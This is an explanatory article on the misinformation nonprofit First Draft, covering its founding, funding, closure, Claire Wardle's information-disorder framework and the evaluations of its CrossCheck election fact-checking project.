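# First Draft: the misinformation nonprofit and its early warnings on synthetic media

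## First Draft from its founding in 2015 to its closure in 2022

First Draft was a nonprofit that studied false and misleading material online and trained journalists to deal with it. It started in June 2015 as a coalition of nine groups interested in footage from social media, and closed in June 2022. Claire Wardle, a communication researcher who had earlier trained journalists at the BBC, was its best-known leader.

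Misinformation, in the sense that First Draft helped popularize, is false information that people share without meaning harm, while disinformation is false information that they knowingly share to cause harm. Verification means establishing who made a piece of online content, when and where, and whether it shows what people claim. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. First Draft began with verification. Disinformation became a larger part of its work from 2017, and its warnings about deepfakes came mostly in its later years.

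### Eyewitness footage and the founding coalition

By 2015, bystanders with phones were often the first people to film a news event. Fortune (2015) cited live video from Tahrir Square during the Egyptian revolution and clips of American police officers shooting black men. YouTube alone held more than 5 million hours of news video, according to *Google takes three big steps into eyewitness news*, a June 2015 article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. Editors who wanted to use such clips had to work out who had filmed them and where, often on deadline. Alastair Reid, the managing editor of First Draft's website, told Poynter (2015), the news site of an American journalism institute, that major outlets published something false from social media every week and perhaps every day. Reid was giving an impression rather than a count, and he was launching a remedy at the time.

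According to First Draft's later account, Steve Grove and Olivia Ma of Google News Lab, the company's unit for dealing with journalists, proposed the coalition to a group of verification specialists they gathered in New York in April 2015. They also came up with the name. Google announced the coalition on 18 June 2015, the same day as a feed of verified YouTube clips and a project on human rights video.

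Poynter listed nine members, including Google News Lab itself. Storyful was a business that found and checked social media content for newsrooms around the clock. Bellingcat ran crowdsourced investigations, Meedan built verification software, and Eyewitness Media Hub, which Wardle had co-founded, studied how newsrooms used and misused other people's footage. Reported.ly was the social media reporting unit of the publisher First Look Media. The other members were Emergent, Verification Junkie and Dig Deeper. Journalism.co.uk's June article lists SAM Desk instead of Dig Deeper, which Poynter listed in November, so the membership may have changed between the announcement and the website's launch that autumn.

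The coalition's early help was practical. Its verification guide, a leaflet that folded into a booklet, gave five steps for checking a photograph and five for a video, each graded like a traffic light. A journalist who had not spoken to the source of a picture and could not confirm its date or location was still at red and would be very unwise to publish. Green on all five steps meant, among other things, that the journalist had spoken to the source, examined the technical data the camera stored in the image file and matched the landmarks. Reid admitted that full certainty was rarely possible because some hoaxers are very skilled. Reid based the guide's reliability on the members' long experience and cited no trial of the method.

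### Who led it

Wardle had come to the subject through research and newsrooms. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she lectured at Cardiff University from 2004 to 2009, then spent three years as a full-time consultant to the BBC, where she built an organisation-wide training programme on eyewitness media and verification. She then worked as director of news partnerships at Storyful and head of social media at the UN refugee agency, before joining Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism as research director in 2015.

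Jenni Sargent, First Draft's first managing director, ran the organization in its first two years. She started the Partner Network, which from September 2016 brought newsrooms, universities and civil society groups together with the social media platforms. By October 2017 the network had 82 core partners, 45 academic partners and seven technology companies. Sargent also developed CrossCheck, a project in which competing newsrooms investigated false claims together during the 2017 French election.

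Accounts of who founded First Draft differ. European Science-Media Hub's *Jenni Sargent* credits Sargent, Wardle's biographies call her a co-founder, and First Draft thanked Ma and Grove in its farewell messages for "having this crazy idea in the first place". These accounts are compatible if "founding" covers the proposal, the coalition and the organisation that Sargent and Wardle made out of it, but it is misleading to treat First Draft as one person's creation.

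### Harvard and independence

For several years First Draft had no charitable status of its own, so established charities received grants on its behalf, an arrangement known as fiscal sponsorship. Rita Allen Foundation's *First Draft News (a sponsored project of Meedan)* lists Meedan as a sponsor, and Democracy Fund's *First Draft News* lists another, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. In October 2017 First Draft, now led by Wardle and with four full-time employees, joined Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the media and politics. That autumn she and Hossein Derakhshan published the report on "information disorder" that made her widely known.

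Wardle explained Harvard's appeal in Nieman Lab's *The scale of misinformation online is global* (2017). First Draft had been working out of someone's living room when misinformation suddenly became a public obsession. Harvard could supply researchers, graduate students and a name recognised abroad.

The arrangement lasted little more than a year. In February 2019, Poynter (2019) reported that the two had parted after what First Draft called a series of miscommunications. In hindsight, Wardle described the move to Harvard as an acquisition. Harvard had expected her staff to become part of the Shorenstein Center, down to their job titles, and by the autumn of 2018, she said, it was moving to drop the First Draft name. New programmes also had to pass a university ethics process that could take months, a serious obstacle to setting up a monitoring project before an election. Wardle saw no malice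 in this. The Shorenstein Center gave Poynter only a short statement that praised First Draft's work but did not explain the split, so the only reasons on record are First Draft's.

First Draft became an independent charity in 2019. It opened an office in London and a bureau at the City University of New York's journalism school, and advertised for editorial, research and training staff. A Sydney bureau followed in the same year, hosted by the University of Technology Sydney. Earlier projects had stopped on election day, but First Draft now wanted newsrooms to keep monitoring afterwards and to include false claims about health and science.

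### Who paid, and what critics made of it

Google supported First Draft from the start. Other funders included the Facebook Journalism Project, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Democracy Fund, the Knight Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The 'Big Lie' That Fanned the Flames* (2021). The Knight Foundation's money came with First Draft's move to Harvard, and Poynter (2017) reported the amount as $250,000. The Ford Foundation gave $750,000 in general support for the two years from April 2020. That month, Google increased its support as part of a $6.5 million programme for groups countering false claims about the coronavirus.

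Some people in the field thought such money compromised the groups that took it. Columbia Journalism Review described an investigation by the reporters' collective Investigate Europe into a European Union expert group on misinformation, on which Wardle served in 2018. Members of the group alleged that threats to funding had deterred criticism of Facebook. They also described softer pressure from journalism organizations funded by technology companies, and some of these organizations had allegedly not disclosed the funding. One member said that Google's representatives "had some allies at the table". Investigate Europe named First Draft, the Reuters Institute at Oxford and Poynter's fact-checking network as recipients of Google money.

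First Draft had publicly thanked Google for its support in 2017, so the funding was no secret. The Columbia Journalism Review's account does not identify any particular position that First Draft softened. Still, Wardle had argued in the Nieman Lab interview that an organisation without "any skin in the game" should broker talks between platforms and their critics, and a group that Google had convened and helped to fund was an odd candidate for that role. Wardle argued that regular contact with platform staff made First Draft's work better informed, and the funding did not stop her from criticising the companies in public. In the same interview she asked them to be more open about how they demoted content, and in 2021 she co-wrote a British Medical Journal article on the platforms' handling of vaccine misinformation, with "Too Little, Too Late" in its title. It is much harder to tell from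 outside whether the funding influenced which projects First Draft chose.

First Draft also drew criticism from the political right. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, calls it a collective of left-leaning media companies and accuses it of developing guidelines for "policing narratives" on controversial subjects. The profile is partisan and cites no case in which First Draft caused a platform to remove lawful speech. First Draft trained journalists and published advice, and had no power to remove posts itself. But Wardle did work with governments, so people who distrust official judgements about what is false have reason to ask what advice she gave. Her curriculum vitae lists consulting in 2021 and 2022 for the US Surgeon General's office and a vaccine unit at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and membership in 2021 of a British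 government forum on countering disinformation.

### The closure

On 14 June 2022, First Draft announced that it was closing and that its mission would continue at a new Information Futures Lab in Brown University's School of Public Health. In *Update from First Draft Executive Director Claire Wardle*, Wardle (2022) gave two main reasons. The problems had changed since 2015, with the same tactics and actors appearing in vaccine disinformation, elections and the argument over gun violence, and Brown offered resources and colleagues from other disciplines.

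Wardle also listed First Draft's work: training more than 10,000 journalists, public health professionals and community leaders, running projects in almost 20 elections, and working in 60 countries and nine languages. She put the team at almost 100 staff, which probably means everyone who had ever worked there. These are First Draft's own totals, and Wardle did not explain how they were counted. The training total may count a person who attended one webinar the same as a reporter who spent ten weeks on an election project. The total is at least plausible, since Paul Cheung of the Knight Foundation told Inside Philanthropy in January 2021 that First Draft had trained over 3,000 journalists in a year. However, the foundation funded First Draft, and Cheung joined First Draft's board that August.

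Wardle thanks the funders in the letter but doesn't otherwise discuss First Draft's finances. ProPublica's *First Draft News Inc* collects the American entity's tax filings, which provide some of the missing information.

| Year | Grants and donations | Income from services | Total revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $955,000 | $4,000 | $960,421 | $501,717 | $458,704 |
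| 2020 | $3,719,559 | $100,000 | $3,837,384 | $2,209,807 | $2,086,281 |
| 2021 | $1,037,500 | $907,782 | $1,946,147 | $2,335,134 | $1,697,294 |
| 2022 | $75,000 | $425,253 | $500,721 | $1,473,112 | $724,905 |
| 2023 (to October) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $724,905 | $0 |

Grants and donations fell by almost three quarters between 2020 and 2021, before anyone announced a closure. Part of that fall may be due to bookkeeping, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in full in the year it is promised, and Ford made its two-year award in 2020. Income was also low in 2022, but that may be because a group that is shutting down has little reason to raise money. The filings show that the American entity had not run out of funds. It went into 2022 with about $1.7 million, somewhat less than a year's spending at the previous rate. Shrinking grant income would have given the board a good reason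 to look for a larger host, but that is an inference. The accounts may also be incomplete, since a related organisation, not the New York entity, paid the treasurer in 2020.

In its final filing, which Intellispect reproduces, First Draft reported distributing its remaining assets as grants to organisations with similar missions. It gave $50,000 to the new lab in 2022, according to Grantable's *First Draft News Inc*.

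Wardle wrote that the team joining the lab was in the United States and Sydney, but did not mention what became of the staff in London. She also did not explain why First Draft would now give up its name to join a university, three years after leaving another university partly to keep that name. She had been a professor at Brown since January 2022, which may have made the decision easier.

### The Information Futures Lab and after

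Wardle co-directed the new lab with Stefanie Friedhoff, a health and science journalist who had created research translation projects during the Covid-19 pandemic. Brown University's *School of Public Health launches new lab to combat misinformation* describes a wider brief than First Draft's, covering missing data and outdated public communication as well as misinformation. Early projects included a partnership with the World Health Organization and work with community groups on vaccination. Wardle said at the launch that people in public health, libraries, government agencies and technology platforms were trying creative responses every day, but that too often nobody evaluated them.

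First Draft announced that its Australian team would stay at the University of Technology Sydney as an official partner of the lab. The Centre for Media Transition's *First Draft* dates the hosting arrangement to the end of 2022. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, took over First Draft's website and has promised to host it permanently, so the guides and research reports remain free to read.

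The lab has since moved further from newsroom verification. In 2024 the Information Futures Lab published an analysis of how rarely online discussion of climate change mentions health, and a study of the housing information Rhode Island tenants could not find. In July 2025 it was promoting a Civic Information Index, which lets users compare American counties on local news and civic engagement. It was still active in March 2026, when Brown University's *Information Futures Lab welcomes 2026 visiting fellows* (2026) introduced six fellows and identified Friedhoff as director. The lab was then seeking money to fund its fellows and their pilot projects more directly.

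Wardle no longer runs the lab. An undated Brown University biography, *Claire Wardle*, lists her as an associate professor of communication at Cornell University. She probably moved after March 2024, because a curriculum vitae whose last talk is from that month still gives her Brown address. Brown's staff directory still lists her as an adjunct professor, with an old biography that describes her as the lab's co-director.

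## The framework for classifying false and harmful information

Researchers and governments still use the vocabulary that Wardle developed at First Draft, although she has since lost faith in much of it. She wanted it to replace the phrase "fake news", which journalists, academics and politicians were using by early 2017. Wardle thought the phrase inaccurate because most of the material she saw was genuine but used out of context, and much of it was memes, videos and old photographs that did not look like news. Politicians around the world were also using the phrase to attack news organizations they disliked. Wardle (2019) added in *Understanding Information Disorder*, a guide for journalists, that audiences had come to associate the phrase with outlets such as CNN and the BBC, so reporters who repeated it gave it legitimacy.

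### Seven types of content

Wardle proposed seven types of misleading content in *Fake news. It's complicated*, a February 2017 article for First Draft's website. The definitions and examples below follow her 2019 guide.

| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satire or parody | A joke that may fool people, with no intent to harm | A French satirical site "reported" that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands, and partisan Facebook pages spread the claim |
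| False connection | A headline, picture or caption that the content does not support | A sensational headline on an ordinary article |
| Misleading content | A slanted use of information to frame an issue or person | A newspaper graphic compared two presidents' judicial appointments with gavels drawn out of scale |
| False context | Genuine content with false information about its context | A 2015 photograph of Syrian refugees, posted in 2018 as a migrant "caravan" heading for the US |
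| Imposter content | A false claim to come from a genuine source | An image with the BBC's logo told British voters in 2017 that voting took place over two days |
| Manipulated content | Genuine material that someone has altered to deceive | An altered video showed a school shooting survivor tearing up the US Constitution, when she had torn up a gun target |
| Fabricated content | Entirely false new material | A website announced in 2016 that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump |

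Many people objected to including satire. Wardle kept it because some hoaxers call their work satire to escape fact-checkers, and because a joke loses the cues that mark it as a joke as people share screenshots of it.

The order of the types is more questionable than the types themselves. In 2017 Wardle described it as a scale that loosely measured the intent to deceive, but in the 2019 guide it runs from low harm to high harm, which is a different measure. One of the guide's examples of fabrication, at the "high harm" end, is a video of an eagle snatching a baby in a park. Students made it for a class assignment, and it drew more than 40 million views but presumably did little damage.

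### The Council of Europe report

Later that year, Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, a writer and researcher, built a more general scheme in their report for the Council of Europe. First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder* summarizes it. They sorted information by whether it was false and whether the person sharing it meant harm. False information is disinformation if the sharer means harm and misinformation otherwise. They coined the word "malinformation" for genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public. Wardle's usual examples are revenge porn and the emails that Russian agents stole from Hillary Clinton's campaign and leaked in 2016. They called all three categories "information disorder."

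Wardle and Derakhshan also divided each case into three elements: the agent responsible for a message, the message itself, and the interpreter who receives it. The message goes through three phases, in which someone creates it, someone produces it in a form that others can see, and someone distributes it. These may be three different people. They wanted these distinctions because remedies depend on them. Cutting off advertising income, for instance, may stop a hoaxer who works for money but will have little effect on a foreign government.

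In the report, Wardle and Derakhshan drew on the communication scholar James Carey to explain why people share such material. Carey stressed that communication, besides transmitting information, serves as a ritual through which people represent the beliefs they share and act out a drama of "contending forces in the world". Someone who posts a story about a hated politician may be showing friends which side they are on. Wardle and Derakhshan argued that this is why content that arouses anger, fear or contempt spreads so well on platforms where people perform for likes and comments. Carey's view also suggests that an accurate correction can fail because it refutes a claim without offering people another way to belong.

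### The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi

On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at a conference about a failed meeting with President Trump. An altered recording soon spread in which she seemed to slur her words. *'Sexist' videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* (Harwell, 2019) reported that the footage ran at about 75 percent of its original speed. Someone also appeared to have adjusted the pitch, possibly because slowing a voice makes it deeper. Associated Press (2019) journalists who had followed the event found her coherent throughout.

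The clip was a cheapfake: misleading media made without AI, by slowing, cutting or relabelling real footage. Wardle, in *The Age of Information Disorder*, classed it as manipulated content. The first agent was an unknown editor, who had the idea of making Pelosi look drunk (creation) and slowed the footage (production). A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog then posted the best-known copy (distribution). *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (Valverde, 2019), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that this copy had at least 2.4 million views and 47,000 shares within two days. The interpreters included commenters who called Pelosi "drunk" and "a babbling mess".

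Wardle discussed the slowed clip again in Scientific American's *Misinformation Has Created a New World Disorder*, attributing it to "an agent of disinformation". It became misinformation when viewers who believed it shared it with their friends. Because the labels describe an act of sharing, the same video can carry both. Wardle thought later news coverage had "undoubtedly" shown the clip to many more people, though she gave no figures.

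Suppose the editor had used AI to generate a video of a drunken Pelosi from scratch. Wardle classed deepfakes as fabricated content, so the clip would move one row down the table. It would still be false, and the editor's purpose and viewers' reasons for sharing it would be the same. Only the production phase would differ. This helps explain why First Draft treated deepfakes as one technique among many. The web version of its guide, *Understanding Information disorder*, covers them in a few lines at the end as the "next wave" of fabrication. One of its two examples is a synthetic clip of Mark Zuckerberg, which Instagram left up. The broadcaster CBS challenged the clip for using its logo, an objection it might have raised against any imposter content.

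The scheme leaves out whether an original recording exists, which matters to a fact-checker. Valverde's experts could compare the Facebook clip with a broadcaster's recording of the same speech, but no such recording exists for a speech that never took place.

### Objections to the categories

Intent is hard to determine, even in the Pelosi case. Harwell could not find out where the clip came from, and experts told Valverde that deliberate editing is harder to prove than distortion, because poor streaming can also distort a recording. The adjusted pitch makes an accident unlikely, but it does not show whether the editor hoped to deceive people or to mock Pelosi. Politics WatchDog insisted that it had never claimed she was drunk.

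Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, posted the clip, called her speech pattern "bizarre", and later deleted the tweet (Nichols, 2019). If he thought the clip was genuine and also hoped to damage an opponent, he fits neither definition, because disinformation requires knowing that the content is false and misinformation requires meaning no harm. Wardle was inconsistent about this. In *The Age of Information Disorder* she defined misinformation as content whose sharers do not realize it is false, but gave as an example someone who says they don't care whether a post is true.

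Researchers disagree about how much intent should matter in defining misinformation. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 misinformation specialists, in which 43% defined misinformation simply as false and misleading information and 30% defined it as such information spread unintentionally. The paper itself does not distinguish sharply between misinformation and disinformation. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) puts both under "disinformation" and then classifies the author's presumed aim, such as undermining public institutions or changing political views. These labels may be useful for training software, but they are annotators' inferences from the text.

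Falseness can be almost as difficult to judge. The day after the Pelosi speech, Trump tweeted a different video, which condensed a 21-minute news conference into about 30 seconds of her pauses and stumbles without altering her voice. Wardle classifies this as misleading content, but she admitted that when an engineer once asked her to define "misleading", she could say little more than "you just know". The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, describes a much more widely seen case. In January 2021, the Chicago Tribune ran a story under a headline about a "healthy" doctor whose death, two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination, federal health officials were investigating. More than 54 million people in the US saw the story on Facebook. Although the doctor had in fact died, the American Psychological Association later cited the story as a prime example of misinformation.

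The term "malinformation" has drawn political objections because it covers true statements. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted the word and defined it as genuine information, typically private or revealing, that a campaign may distribute to harm someone's reputation. FIRE, an American free speech group, points out in *Government attempts to label speech misinformation, disinformation, and malinformation* that this definition could describe a campaign advertisement or investigative journalism. The department's cybersecurity agency applied the word more broadly, to anything "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, a House committee objected that the government would then decide how much context a true statement needs.

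The agency's wording had a precedent at First Draft. The 2019 guide placed "much of the content we're now seeing" under malinformation because people were reframing genuine material, although false context was already one of the seven types of misinformation and disinformation. The category began with stolen emails and intimate pictures, but had widened to include badly captioned photographs. FIRE is right that it is too vague to support any official power over speech. However, FIRE's main cases are Facebook's suppression of coverage of Hunter Biden's laptop and a vaccine sceptic's removal from Twitter, and in both the stated concern was propaganda or misinformation. These cases are evidence that officials misjudge what is false, but they provide little evidence of how anyone has used the malinformation category.

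### Wardle's own criticism

In *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Wardle called the three terms "an overly simple, tidy framework I no longer find useful". She argued that researchers had become so absorbed in labelling individual posts that they missed the pattern the posts formed together.

Wardle's main example is "Lynda", a fictional woman based on many people Wardle follows online. Lynda is convinced that vaccines are dangerous. She searches for new scientific papers, watches regulators' hearings and reads the leaflets that come with vaccines, then shares what she finds. She wants to warn people about a health system she believes has harmed her or someone she loves. She isn't passing on rumours carelessly or trying to hurt anyone or make money. Much of what she posts is accurate, such as a scientist's remark that more research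 is needed, but she uses it to support a false story, perhaps that governments want vaccines for population control.

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) presents the framework as a grid of truth and intent, with a dash in the cell for true information shared without malice. Lynda's accurate posts belong in that cell and reveal a gap in the framework, which has no category for them.

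Wardle's alternative was to study narratives, the larger stories that give single posts their meaning. She compared posts to drops of water that are harmless individually but wear a groove in stone over time. The Pelosi clip fits this description. Since January 2019, PolitiFact had debunked several false claims that Pelosi was drunk, some based only on a photograph taken out of context. A viewer who had seen a few of these would have needed little persuasion to believe the next.

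Wardle also complained that funders divide the subject by topic, country and scheduled event, while someone like Lynda may move from vaccines to election fraud to climate denial. Her best evidence came from a study First Draft published in November 2020 of 20 million social media posts about Covid-19 vaccines, which her team had collected without first looking for falsehoods. The most frequent theme on all three platforms was liberty. People were more likely to discuss whether anyone would force them to have a vaccine than whether the vaccines were safe, but agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were equipped to talk only about safety, effectiveness and need. Wardle had weaker evidence that people like Lynda produce an outsize share of harmful material, and she presented this as a suspicion.

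She proposed a permanent global body to monitor information across languages and subjects, with central funding to keep it independent of governments and technology companies. She argued that officials, librarians and journalists should learn to listen to the public's questions before issuing answers, and that funders should spend less on removing bad content and more on local sources of good information. Her examples were a project that trains barbers and salon owners to advise customers on health, and El Tímpano, a news site for Spanish speakers in Oakland, California. She also wanted more teaching of source-checking techniques, and expected the effort to take decades.

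The 2017 report already contained some of this, including Carey's idea of communication as ritual. That idea explains Lynda better than the report's three definitions do, but the definitions caught on instead. Wardle's first article had warned of "atoms" of propaganda, and in 2023 she used the same word for the narrow view she was rejecting.

A fact-checker can show that someone slowed a video, but it is much harder to show that a broad narrative about government or medicine is false, especially when its parts are true. *How to Clean Up Our Information Environments* (2023), a set of replies to an essay by Wardle, includes one from a physician at Weill Cornell Medicine who welcomed the essay but thought it was unclear where to draw the line with such narratives. Anyone who wanted platforms to act against them would also face the free speech objection to malinformation.

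### The categories since 2023

The other reply came from a journalist and former US broadcasting official, who agreed with Wardle's new direction but said the original terms had clarified a confused subject. *Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024) likewise calls her efforts to define terms crucial for researchers and the public. The distinctions can also keep reporters from calling someone a liar for an honest mistake. In 2018, for example, a man shared a photograph of a child in a cage without realizing that protesters had staged it, so he was spreading misinformation rather than disinformation.

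Later researchers have tended to keep the framework's terms but change the rest of it. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) keeps the three types but revises the phases and elements so that researchers can trace a narrative over time. QUT (2025), an Australian university, explains misinformation and disinformation to the public and describes malinformation as less common.

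In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) show how much a finding can depend on how researchers define misinformation. A study that counted only false claims from unreliable clickbait sites found that the average user saw very little misinformation, while research that included hyperpartisan material from mainstream outlets found much larger effects. Pasquetto et al. ask researchers to state what they are counting and why they consider it misleading. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (2024) goes further, arguing that misinformation cannot be reliably quantified because identifying it depends on context. It proposes studying disagreement instead.

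Abbas and colleagues collected 409 laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information, and found that the annual number of new measures rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025. They chose measures by purpose, not wording, so the total does not show how many lawmakers adopted Wardle and Derakhshan's vocabulary. Since 2023, new rules have increasingly dealt with platforms' systems, remedies for victims and provenance (records of where a media file came from and how it was edited). Bans on falsehood and criminal penalties for harm remain among the most common approaches, and officials who enforce them still have to decide what is false and, often, what the speaker intended.

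## Newsroom collaborations and what their evaluations found

In its election projects, First Draft asked journalists from rival newsrooms to decide together what was false. Electionland, which First Draft joined for the American presidential election of November 2016, inspired these projects. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, wanted to find out on election day where people were having trouble voting. Wardle recalled in her foreword to *The Impact of CrossCheck on Journalists & the Audience* by Smyrnaios, Chauvet and Marty (2017) that more than 600 journalism students and 400 reporters around the country took part, with another 150 journalists at a hub in New York.

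French journalists then suggested a project for their own presidential election. More than 40 of them met First Draft in Paris on 6 January 2017. The project, CrossCheck, opened on 27 February, after a three-day boot camp in Normandy, and ran until 5 May, two days before the final vote. Ten journalism students worked as its editors, and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) made the final decision on every article.

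### How CrossCheck handled a rumour

One of the rumours concerned Arabic lessons. On 31 March the French education minister, Najat Vallaud-Belkacem, met her Tunisian counterpart. The Tunisian website Business News reported that they had agreed on teaching Arabic in French primary schools, and the French magazine Valeurs actuelles picked up the story.

CrossCheck noticed such claims in two ways. Its editors monitored social media with CrowdTangle and NewsWhip, tools that show which posts are attracting unusual attention. NewsWhip also predicts how much more attention a post will attract in the next 24 hours. Members of the public could also send in questions through a form on the website, and one of them asked whether Arabic was to become compulsory in primary schools. The form delivered each question to Slack, the messaging service where the journalists worked together, and had delivered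 621 by mid-June.

The journalists then had to decide whether to cover the rumour. They prioritised claims about the campaign and claims that nobody had investigated. They also followed a policy of strategic silence, which meant not reporting a rumour that few people had seen, because a report could spread it further. The Arabic story did not fit these rules well, because it was about a serving minister, not a candidate, and a journalist at Le Monde had debunked a similar claim the previous September. The journalist who handled it noted this but thought a reminder would do no harm.

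The journalists then worked through a shared checklist in an online tool called Check. It covered whether this was the original version of the claim, who had made it and what independent evidence there was. They traced the Valeurs actuelles article to the Tunisian report, and found that a parody site had since joked about it. More importantly, they found that neither the article nor the report had explained that Arabic would be optional, like English, Spanish or German. They marked the story "caution". In a box for the motive behind the post, someone wrote that it was meant to discredit the Socialist government, but nothing else in the Check entry supports that guess.

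At least two newsrooms had to endorse a finding by adding their logos. On 28 April, for example, a Le Monde journalist used Slack to ask the other newsrooms to approve a check on whether Emmanuel Macron wanted to abolish family allowances. A student editor would then write a debunk, an article showing how journalists established that a claim was false or misleading. After AFP reviewed the debunk, it went online in French and English with a verdict and the logos beside it. If the verdict was "false", an icon showed the type of falsehood, such as "manipulated" or "satire", from a list much like Wardle's seven types.

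CrossCheck published 67 of these articles, and its partners ran 276 of their own. Smyrnaios and colleagues count more than 100 journalists in 33 newsrooms. First Draft's page *CrossCheck France* lists 37 "newsroom partners", probably by mistake, because First Draft's *Research on CrossCheck journalists and readers suggests positive impact for project* gives 37 as the total for newsrooms, universities, nonprofits and technology companies.

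### The commissioned evaluation

First Draft commissioned the study by Smyrnaios and colleagues to find out what had worked. In June 2017 they interviewed 16 people who had worked on the project, mostly its more active members. To recruit readers, they emailed everyone who had sent in a question and posted on CrossCheck's Facebook page. Twenty-nine people completed a 50-question survey and seven gave interviews. The researchers also used software to find the main themes in readers' questions, Facebook comments, tweets and press articles.

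First Draft described the evaluators as independent. Two were university researchers, but the third, Sophie Chauvet, had been one of CrossCheck's project editors, so she was partly assessing her own work. Her involvement does not make the findings wrong, and the evaluators were frank in the report about their small samples.

The journalists were enthusiastic. They said they had learned new techniques by using the tools every day and watching how colleagues elsewhere checked claims, although the most experienced web journalists felt they had gained less. First Draft had hoped to learn whether live debunking teaches verification better than a classroom does. The interviews could not be used to determine this, because CrossCheck had also invited all the participants to the boot camp and nobody tested their skills before or after.

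The participating journalists were proudest that CrossCheck never had to issue a correction. One tradeoff was speed, since a finding could wait several hours on Slack for a second newsroom to approve it. One journalist remembered colleagues objecting that it was too soon to call a story false, and being proved right a couple of hours later. Ten weeks without a correction is a good record for journalists who mostly had other jobs at the same time. However, CrossCheck could drop any claim it was unsure of, which should have kept mistakes rare, and there is no figure for how often the same newsrooms correct their ordinary fact-checks.

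Readers said they trusted the articles more because several newsrooms stood behind them and because they could follow the evidence. Some had begun to look up who owned a website or to be suspicious of shocking headlines. Trust did not always lead to closer reading. One reader had not finished a single article because the verdict was enough. Contrary to First Draft's aim, another had learned from CrossCheck "to distrust everything".

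These readers liked CrossCheck enough to answer 50 questions about it. Most had a university degree and the youngest was 35, whereas the largest audience for CrossCheck's most popular video was men aged 25 to 34. Some Facebook commenters were less friendly, accusing the alliance of mainstream bias or resenting its advertisements in their feeds. The journalists had worried about looking partisan because so many of the false claims were about Macron. He was also the subject of 35.5% of the public's questions, compared with 8.2% for his opponent, Marine Le Pen.

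The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone's beliefs or vote changed. A few respondents said they had used a debunk to talk friends out of a voting decision. Smyrnaios and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small, and of the wrong kind, to show whether CrossCheck reduced the influence of disinformation.

### Silence and screenshots

Participants found strategic silence harder to practise than to agree on. One said they had "never managed to define a threshold" for how widely a rumour must spread before it deserves an article. Another thought 30,000 shares were plenty, but colleagues asked why anyone should debunk things that only "suckers" would share. Satire caused the most trouble. Journalists who debunked a joke seemed to be stating the obvious, but ignoring it might leave hundreds of thousands of people believing it.

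Making the decision jointly had one clear advantage, because if only one newsroom holds back, its competitors can still publish the rumour. But the evaluation does not track any of the rumours CrossCheck left alone. Some may have died out and others may have spread unanswered, so the case for silence still rests on the journalists' judgement.

CrossCheck also found that its own articles were spreading some of the fakes. Early articles used a screenshot of the false post as their main picture. When someone shared an article, the social network automatically displayed that picture, so people scrolling past saw the fake again. AFP designed a graphic template to go with such images. This is probably the project's most useful practical lesson, although Smyrnaios and colleagues point out that the effect of the new design still needed research.

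### Experiments on the articles

The day after the election, Nieman Lab's *The French election is over* (2017) quoted a warning that it would be hubris to tell everyone to copy CrossCheck before social scientists had studied the data. First Draft announced in *Research Begins on the Visual Effectiveness of CrossCheck* that it had won a grant for experiments with Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023) reported the results in *Combatting rumors around the French election*. They tested ten real CrossCheck articles in four experiments. Participants rated the accuracy of a rumour from 0 to 10, read the article about it and rated the rumour again. The averages below leave out two articles whose rumours were partly true.

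| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 in the US | Headline as a question or a denial | 4.19 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 341 in the US | Headline, and a memory quiz for half the readers | 4.41 | 1.78 (2.60 a week later) |
| 3 | 623 in France | One, four or seven newsroom logos | 4.69 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 172 in France, all reading the same article | One, four or seven newsroom logos | 5.06 | 3.91 |

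The articles reduced belief in the rumours in both countries, but by much less in France, where the election was held. Most of the Americans had read little or nothing about the election and had no side to defend. French readers knew the candidates and, according to surveys that Fazio and colleagues cite, trust their news media far less than Americans do. The experiments cannot show which of these differences explains the gap. In the third experiment, Le Pen's voters believed the rumours 0.9 points more than Macron's voters did after reading the articles, even after adjustment for their initial beliefs. Half of the ten articles dealt with rumours about Macron, so this does not show that the right is generally harder to correct.

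Extra logos made no detectable difference to belief, or to how credible or biased the article seemed. Displaying multiple logos was the central idea of CrossCheck's design, and readers in the commissioned survey had praised it. Fazio's French participants had not chosen to follow CrossCheck, and half of them in the third experiment and 60% in the fourth thought the article was biased. They tended to remember about three logos regardless of how many they had seen. Fazio and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the logos because they were on the right of the page, where websites often put advertisements. The single logo in the third experiment was AFP's, which many French people already trust, so the researchers used the broadcaster France 24's logo in the fourth and got the same result.

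The logos may still have helped. Every version of the article had at least one, so one logo may be better than none. The third experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because it could reliably detect only one of about a point or more on the scale, which is more than the whole effect that reading the article had in France.

CrossCheck also always phrased its headlines as questions, partly to avoid restating false claims, but plain denials worked just as well. Only about a third of the American readers in the first experiment and about a quarter of the French readers in the third could identify the type of falsehood named on the label. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped Wardle's categories would help the public.

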